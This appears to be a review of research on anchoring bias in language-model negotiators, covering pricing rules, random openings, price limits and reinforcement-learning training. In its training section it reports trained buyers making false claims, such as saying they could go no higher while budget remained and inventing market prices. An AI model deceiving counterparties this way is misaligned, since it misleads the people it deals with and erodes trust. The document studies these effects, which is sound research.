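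| Model | Related number | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The larger models mostly ignored the slot machine but still followed a related number on about a third of the questions. The two columns use different cutoffs, so the gap between them is only approximate. The researchers also chose questions whose answers the models did not know, so some movement toward a related number could be reasonable inference.

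The paper reports that conventional remedies did not eliminate anchoring and that reasoning helped most. In its comparison of models, however, the two reasoning models did only slightly better than GPT-4o. They showed anchoring on 22% and 25% of all questions, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. With only 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

Lou and Sun, by contrast, found the most consistent anchoring in their strongest models. The expert predictions they used concerned future events, about which the models had little other information. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also often gave the same answer 30 times in a row, so even a small shift was statistically clear. GPT-3.5's answers varied more, which could hide a shift of the same size. A stronger model can therefore look more consistently anchored even if its answers shift no further than a weaker model's.

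Differences in the models' confidence may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since Owusu and Feldman linked confidence to resistance to anchoring. They also found that high anchors have a stronger effect than low ones. If that holds in bargaining, an extreme opening offer from the other side is a greater risk for buyers than for sellers.

A seller's opening price is more like an expert's prediction than a number from a slot machine, because it is about the item and comes from someone who may know more about it than the buyer. A model's resistance to irrelevant numbers is therefore weak evidence that it can resist a seller's opening price.

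### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several independent estimates reduces random errors but not an error they share. If the $600 opening raises every estimate of the camera's value by $40, it raises the average by $40 too.

Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates in a single answer and took the weighted average. The estimates are not independent, because the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes the later ones. In the test with random numbers, the high number was about 2.25 times the low one. When Qwen3-8B gave one estimate, its answers after the high number were about 2.15 times its answers after the low one. With five estimates, this ratio fell to 1.32, but for gpt-oss-120b it rose from 1.03 to 1.17.

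These ratios come from average anchoring indices, which Jhang reports as descriptive results, not confirmed effects. The request helped a model that had followed the number almost completely, lowering its index from 0.946 to 0.338, but seems to have added some anchoring to a model that had nearly ignored the number, whose index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. One possible reason is that a model looking for five different answers is more likely to include one near the anchor.

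A later experiment suggests that asking for weights can itself make answers worse. It raised average errors by two to three percentage points on two kinds of problem, and widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same question by 3.9 points. Jhang found a difference of less than 0.1 points between using the weights and taking a simple average.

The order of the estimates may matter too. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 10.9 to 19.3 points when it gave five estimates, but fell to 7.3 when it committed to one estimate first. Five separate calls would make the estimates more independent, at about five times the cost.

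### A rule that sets every price

A more drastic remedy takes the choice of price away from the model. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a negotiator for freight brokers, who hire carriers to haul goods for other firms. A pricing system gives each load a minimum rate *m*, a target *g* and a maximum. A formula computes every offer, and the language model only puts it into words. In round *t* of 10, the broker offers

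*m* + (*t*/10)^(1/*β*) × (*g* − *m*)

The exponent is *β* = 3/(100*s*), where *s* is how far the target is above the minimum, as a fraction of the minimum. The broker concedes early when *s* is small, because holding out could save little, and late when *s* is large.

Suppose the minimum is $2,000. If the target is $2,120, *s* is 0.06, *β* is 0.5 and the exponent is 2, so the offer in round 3 is $2,000 + 0.3² × $120 = $2,010.80. If the target is $2,030, *β* is 2 and the exponent is 0.5.

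| Round | Offer with a $2,030 target | Offer with a $2,120 target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,009.49 | $2,001.20 |
| 2 | $2,013.42 | $2,004.80 |
| 3 | $2,016.43 | $2,010.80 |

The broker accepts once the carrier's price is no higher than the broker's own next offer. A high opening price from the carrier cannot raise the broker's offers, because the formula that sets them does not use it.

The target can change during the talks, for example when fuel prices jump. Suppose the target starts at $2,060, which gives an offer of $2,012 in round 2, and then rises to $2,120. The formula would now offer $2,010.80 in round 3, less than in round 2, although the broker can afford more. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by finding the first round on the new schedule whose offer is at least $2,012. That is round 4, so the broker offers $2,019.20 and continues from there.

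When a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, set the prices instead, it took back an earlier offer an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. The GPT-4o-mini buyer that Oh and colleagues describe made the same kind of error, but the freight model's prompt was deliberately written without a rule against it.

Both brokers faced simulated carriers of five types.

| Type of carrier | Deals with the rule | Deals with the language model |
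|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100% | 97.6% |
| Concedes only near the deadline | 100% | 97.1% |
| Opens very high, then barely moves | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Hard-line | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| All five types | 64.4% | 69.6% |

On the deals each closed, the rule saved 69% of the range between the maximum and minimum rates, and the language model saved 64%. This comparison favors the rule, because the rule closed fewer of the difficult deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the averages are 44% for the rule and 45% for the language model. The language model's prompt also included an instruction to concede more as the deadline approached, which probably helped it close deals.

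The rule often failed because it aimed for a target that the researchers set at the midpoint of the range. Hard-line carriers left unless the broker had covered 60% of the range by round 8. Carriers that opened very high left after round 9 if the broker had covered less than 50%, but the rule reaches its target only in round 10. The high opening did not raise the broker's offers, but the broker lost deals it could have afforded.

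### What a fixed rule gives away

A counterparty can learn the rule. With the $2,120 target, the second offer is $3.60 above the first, and the third is $6.00 above the second. These increases have a ratio of 3 to 5, as do the gaps between the squares 1, 4 and 9. A carrier that notices this can work out that the offers started from $2,000 and will reach $2,120 in round 10, so it has good reason to wait.

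In the simulations, carriers benefited from waiting even if they learned nothing. The rule saved 81% of the range with cooperative carriers, but only 67% with carriers that held out until near the deadline. However, the offers lead to the target, so they don't directly reveal the broker's maximum.

The rule also doesn't use the carrier's messages. This protects its prices from planted instructions and false deadlines, but it discards useful information. For example, a carrier might mention that its truck is already near the pickup point and needs a load for the trip home, which suggests that it would accept less, but the rule would still produce the same offer.

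Responding to the carrier's prices is one way to recover some of this information. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rule that copied the carrier's concessions and sometimes made an extra one when talks stalled. It closed 26% of deals with hard-line carriers, compared with 5% for the fixed formula in the same test. But with carriers that opened very high and then barely moved, it copied their tiny concessions and closed 6.5%, compared with 25% for the fixed formula.

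Ignoring messages may do little harm if the model would have misused them, as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested seem to have done. As a compromise, the model could extract specific facts, such as a pickup date, and a program could decide whether they affect the price. Programs can also supply facts that models track poorly, as the displays of remaining time did in negotiations with deadlines.

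### Random openings

A negotiator can also stay too close to its own first offer. Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, tested random opening offers as a remedy. Two copies of a small language model divided a simulated mobile network's bandwidth and computing power, with one representing ordinary data traffic and the other a service that needs very fast responses.

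With the fixed strategy, each model opened with roughly the least capacity that was safe in its simulation. With the random strategy, a program drew each opening from a Weibull distribution, here a single-peaked curve with both ends cut off. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes the same comparison and argues that the fixed strategy's reliable starting point keeps the models at allocations larger than they need.

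If ordinary traffic needed 20 MHz before any safety margin, the fixed opening would be about 21 MHz. The random opening would be between 12 and 22 MHz, most likely near 18. Over 200 trials, random openings raised energy savings to as much as 25% of maximum power use. Average delays increased but stayed within the network's limits.

Most of the random openings were also lower than the fixed one, so the savings may come from asking for less rather than from randomness. Testing a fixed opening of 18 MHz would distinguish the two explanations.

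Choosing the opening price at random could end the habit of asking for round numbers that Ríos and colleagues observed, and would make a seller harder to predict. But some of the random prices would be too low, and the buyer's first offer could still anchor the seller.

### Hard price limits

A program can also block any deal beyond the principal's limit, as the freight negotiator does with its maximum rate. This check works no matter how badly the model misjudges the price. If only the program knows the limit, the model can't reveal it in a message.

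A price limit does not prevent poor deals within that limit. When the camera's buyer and seller kept splitting the difference, raising the seller's opening price from $600 to $700 cost the buyer about $33. Both final prices were below his $600 limit, so the program would have approved either deal.

The limit's usefulness also depends on the number the principal supplies. It would not have stopped the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment who paid more than the retail price.

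A stricter limit would block more poor deals, but also some good ones. Suppose the camera buyer's model usually pays $570, and the buyer lowers its limit from $600 to $540. Each seller who comes down to $540 saves him $30, but each seller who refuses costs him the $30 he would have gained by paying $570. The stricter limit helps only if more than half of the sellers come down.

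## Training negotiators and the weaknesses training adds

A developer who can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can train it to bargain. Prompts, fixed rules and price limits leave those weights unchanged. Three research teams reported this kind of training in 2026, and each produced a negotiator that got a much larger share of the surplus at some stage of its training. Some of these negotiators also lost deals they could have had, and some made false claims.

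### Rewarding a share of the surplus

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model negotiates many times, a program scores each result, and training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did when it scored well. A simple score for a buyer is

- its share of the surplus, for a deal within its price limit
- 0 for no deal
- −1 for offering more than its limit

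Without the penalty, paying $620 for the camera would score 0, the same as walking away, so training would not favor walking away. The scoring program needs both sides' limits as input, so this kind of training takes place in simulations.

One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same sale several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the buyer's limit for the camera is $600 and the seller's is $400, and four attempts end at $540, $500, $440 and without a deal. The buyer scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, for an average of 0.4. Training then makes all the buyer's messages in the $500 and $440 attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. The $440 attempt counts four times as much as the $500 one because it beat the average by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The method doesn't identify which message lowered the price, so a false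 claim in the $440 attempt gets the same credit as the offers around it.

### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward of this form to train Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was a copy of the same model that did not change during training, and a program prevented it from selling below cost. Each training step used 512 negotiations of up to six rounds, eight for each of 64 products.

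The buyer stopped breaking its price limit within the first few steps. Its bargaining took longer to settle.

| Training steps | Buyer's opening offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall from near its limit to far below it | Share of surplus rises |
| 12–20 | Become too low for the seller | Talks drag on and the deal rate reaches its lowest point |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Deals recover |
| 30–60 | Fall again | Deal rate stays near 90% |

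The researchers attribute the last phase to persuasion, because the buyer could now open low without losing deals. They did not test this explanation, and the buyer may instead have learned when to raise its offers. Replacing the buyer's messages with neutral wording while keeping its prices would distinguish the two explanations.

Their sample negotiation leaves room for doubt. The product was a cologne listed at $70, the buyer's limit was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then said $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and finally $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus. But the seller had named $30 as its lowest price in reply to the $10 offer, so the buyer did not have to talk it down to that figure.

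The trained buyer may also have taken its $10 opening offer from the prompt. To show the format of a reply, the prompt included an example in which a buyer says it is tight on budget and offers $10 for an apple. The trained buyer also said it was tight on budget and offered $10. Changing the number in the example would show whether the trained buyer had anchored on it.

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 products excluded from training, first with the familiar seller and then with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never faced.

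| Buyer | Deal rate, familiar seller | Share of surplus, familiar seller | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 seller | Average score, GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73.4% | 23.9% | 60.5% | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92.0% | 83.9% | 75.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 91.4% | 0.18 |

The paper gives 0.41 as both the trained buyer's average score, which counts a lost deal as 0, and its share of the surplus in completed deals. It can't be both, because the buyer reached a deal only 75% of the time. If 0.41 is the average score, the buyer took about 54% of the surplus in completed deals. If it is the share, the average score was about 0.31. The same correction would lower GPT-5.4's score to 0.17, so the trained buyer did better either way.

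Liu and colleagues also gave the seller from training one extra instruction: to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer closed 77%, 73% and 40% of these deals, respectively, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 89%, 64% and 7%. The trained buyer had the higher average score in all three cases. These sellers are a weaker test of transfer than GPT-5.4 as the seller, because they are so similar to the one used in training.

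### Imitation before rewards

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes tries. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, where they used a method they call SocialRL to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on six tasks, including haggling over items from Craigslist. A buyer scored 1 for paying its target price or less, and 0 for paying the full listing price or making no deal. The untrained buyer almost never opened below its target, and reinforcement learning alone did not improve it.

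The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, then used reinforcement learning. The table converts the buyer's average offers into dollars for a camera listed at $600 with a target price of $430.

| Stage | Openings below target | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | $437 | $490 | $500 | $507 |
| After imitation | 71% | $224 | $379 | $416 | $420 |
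| After reinforcement learning too | 78% | $178 | $306 | $393 | $432 |

Imitation accounted for most of the change in the opening offer. Hua and colleagues report that reinforcement learning then slowed the concessions. The first concession did shrink, from $155 to $128, and the second and third offers were lower than after imitation alone. But the later concessions grew, and the fourth offer was slightly higher.

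The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.58 over the whole process, close to GPT-5.1's 0.61 but well below GPT-5.5's 0.75. Imitation also cut the share of the buyer's messages that revealed its target from 52.7% before training to 1.0%.

In a second price-haggling task, called Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its maximum price or its budget, but almost none did after training. Its average opening offer also fell from 96% of its maximum to 36%. If that percentage hardly varied, a seller who knew it could work out the maximum from the opening offer. An offer of $216, for example, would imply a maximum of $600. The paper reports only the average, so it doesn't show whether the offers reveal the maximum in this way.

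Imitation can make a negotiator less firm. In a game about dividing camping supplies, imitation raised the share of games in which the model conceded too much from 17% to 29%, while reinforcement learning without imitation lowered it to 14%.

### Reinforcement learning that undid the gains

Bergemann and colleagues also used imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but the second stage erased most of the gains from the first. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion weights) to imitate DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1. After each stage, they tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which they had not used in training.

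The table shows results against GPT-4.1 in sales where a deal was possible. Each entry estimates the average gain, counting a lost deal as 0, and is the deal rate times the share of surplus per deal, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B buyer | 97% × 23% = 0.23 | 72% × 45% = 0.32 | 96% × 22% = 0.21 |
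| 14B seller | 97% × 39% = 0.38 | 49% × 58% = 0.29 | 99% × 40% = 0.40 |
| 8B buyer | 70% × 22% = 0.16 | 86% × 41% = 0.35 | 70% × 20% = 0.14 |
| 8B seller | 80% × 33% = 0.26 | 70% × 61% = 0.43 | 78% × 32% = 0.25 |

(The paper's text gives 53.5% for the untrained 8B buyer's deal rate, but its detailed results give 70.0%.)

The gains from imitation carried over to negotiations against o3-mini, where the 8B buyer's share rose from 11% to 36% and the 14B buyer's from 13% to 37%. In the fifth of sales where the 8B buyer's limits were lowest, its share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to scale their offers to an item's value instead of memorizing prices.

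Their reward had four parts. A model could earn up to 0.5 for writing its actions in the right format, 0.5 for actions that ran without errors, 0.5 for consistent bargaining, and 1 for its share of the surplus. The surplus part was 0 for both walking away and accepting a losing price, which probably explains why some violations came back after reinforcement learning. In sales where no deal should have happened, the 8B seller made a deal with o3-mini 4.0% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty, like the one in Liu and colleagues' reward, but did not test one.

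They attribute the falling shares to the same part of the reward, which gives nothing without a deal. This explanation seems incomplete, because reinforcement learning lowered the average gain in three of the table's four rows, against the same opponent used in training. That gain is roughly what this part of the reward provides when a deal is possible, so a model that was simply maximizing that part should have kept its firmer style.

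Other parts of the reward may have pushed the models toward quick agreement. A model lost consistency points if it rejected an offer and later accepted a worse one, and a buyer who accepts early avoids that risk. A negotiation that grew too long for the model to process also scored 0 overall. Training without each rule in turn would show whether it contributed.

### The price of firmness

A negotiator that closes 95% of its negotiations and gets 50% of the surplus in each deal gains an average of 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 of the available surplus. A firmer one that gets 65% but closes only 70% gains 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455. On the camera, with its $200 surplus, the averages are $95 and $91. The firmer negotiator would have to close just over 73% of its negotiations to match the other.

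In general, firmness increases a negotiator's overall surplus if its share of the surplus rises by a larger factor than its deal rate falls. Against GPT-4.1, imitation nearly doubled the 14B buyer's share and reduced its deals by about a quarter, so its overall surplus rose. The 14B seller's share rose by less than half while its deal rate nearly halved, so its overall surplus fell.

Firmness also lowers the counterparty's average gain, from 0.475 to 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 in the first example. A principal who hopes to do business with the same supplier again should care about this loss, although none of the rewards here measures it.

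Impasses could become even more common if both principals used firm negotiators. The tests by Liu et al. and Bergemann et al. only paired trained models with off-the-shelf ones, so they don't show how often two trained negotiators would fail to agree.

Negotiators can bargain ambitiously and still reach deals. When Bergemann and colleagues compared five models without extra training, o3 sellers opened at 3.04 times their minimum on average, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. Yet o3 closed 95.6% of its feasible sales, the highest rate among the models, apparently because it conceded quickly after opening high. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had both the smallest share, 24.3%, and the lowest deal rate, 86.4%.

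A lower deal rate can also be what the principal wants. Hua and colleagues trained a scheduling assistant to negotiate meeting times, and 74% of its games ended in a meeting, compared with 92% for a model trained on Marketplace. Because a missed meeting and the principal's worst available slot both score 0, the reported results imply that the scheduling assistant met in the worst slot in 9% of games, compared with about 55% for the Marketplace model. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the principal would rather meet at a bad time than not at all, and the score doesn't measure that preference.

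### Overfitting, false claims and deafness

Impasse is the best documented of the weaknesses that training can add. The evidence for three others is more mixed.

A trained negotiator may overfit, learning habits that work only with its training opponents. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against one seller, then replaced that seller with GPT-5.4. The trained buyer's deal rate fell by 17 percentage points, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's hardly changed. The trained buyer had apparently learned how far it could push the original seller. It still earned more than the other buyers, so the overfitting was partial.

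Training can also overfit a model to one kind of negotiation and make it worse at others. In the work by Hua and colleagues, training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50, but training on meeting times lowered it to 0.17 and also lowered the score for negotiating a job contract from 0.48 to 0.31.

Trained buyers made false claims in two of the studies. The cologne buyer said at $30 that it could "go no higher", although it had another $26 to spend. In the Craigslist task, imitation training raised the share of the buyer's messages that referred to market prices from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task supplied no outside prices for comparison, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model made some of them up. Neither study reports what fraction of all claims was false.

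Neither reward discourages lying. A program could penalize false statements about the buyer's limit, since it has access to the limit. Invented market prices would be harder to penalize, because the program would need to recognize and check each claim. Penalizing lies might also reduce the buyer's share of the surplus, but only to the extent that the lies were lowering the price.

Rewarding a buyer for resisting a seller's pressure could also teach it to ignore everything she says, including true statements about her costs or about a better offer from someone else. This is only an inference, because none of the three studies reports a comparison of true and false claims by the counterparty.

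Some evidence suggests that considering the other side can help a negotiator get better deals. Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write example negotiations in which the negotiator also states what the other side wants and how it will respond. Training a model to imitate these examples instead of ordinary ones raised its Craigslist score from 0.45 to 0.55. Across their trained models, those that better predicted the other side's next move also tended to get better deals, while the ability to infer its preferences showed little relation to results. However, predicting how a seller will react is different from judging whether she is telling the truth.

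### Setting anchors or resisting them

A buyer can get better prices without becoming harder to anchor. Suppose that before training, the camera buyer pays $500 when the seller opens at $550, and $550 when she opens at $650. After training, it pays $430 and $480 for the same openings. It saves $70 in each case, but a $100 higher opening still raises the price it pays by $50, so its anchoring index is 0.5 before and after training.

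The studies mostly show that trained models set better anchors of their own. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the buyer always made the first offer, so no opening offer from the seller could influence it. The buyer did see a list price, but the researchers did not vary it for a given product.

The Craigslist results come a little closer to showing resistance. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at its target and then accepted the full $275. The trained buyer refused $250 and eventually paid $190. But the listing price was the same in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much a higher one would have affected the trained buyer.

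In Bergemann and colleagues' study, the seller named the first price, and imitation training roughly doubled the buyers' share against GPT-4.1. The gain could have come from resisting the seller's opening price, making lower counteroffers, or both. The sellers chose their own opening prices, so these varied with the sellers' costs.

### A before-and-after test

A direct test would run the same negotiations with the model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. A program would play the camera's seller, with a minimum price of $400, and open at $550 or $650 at random. In some runs, the seller would also say that a dealer had offered her $480. The claim would be true in half of those runs, and the program would then refuse anything less than $480. The buyer could check the claim by looking up the dealer's current offers.

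Suppose the trained buyer normally pays about $450. The results would then distinguish three kinds of buyer.

| Trained buyer | Seller opens $100 higher | Seller has a real $480 offer | Seller invents a $480 offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets better anchors but is no harder to anchor | Pays more | Pays at least $480 | Pays more |
| Resists anchors and checks claims | Pays the same | Pays at least $480 | Pays the same |
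| Ignores the seller | Pays the same | Loses the deal | Pays the same |

Random openings alone could not distinguish the last two buyers, since neither responds to such openings. The real offer would distinguish them, because a buyer that ignored it would lose a deal worth up to $120.

Researchers should then replace the program with, in turn, the seller used in training, models from other developers, and a second copy of the trained negotiator. For each opponent, they should report the average gain with lost deals counted as 0, the deal rate, limit violations, and the number of false statements the buyer made. With about 320 negotiations per opponent at each stage, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deal rate from 92% to 85%.
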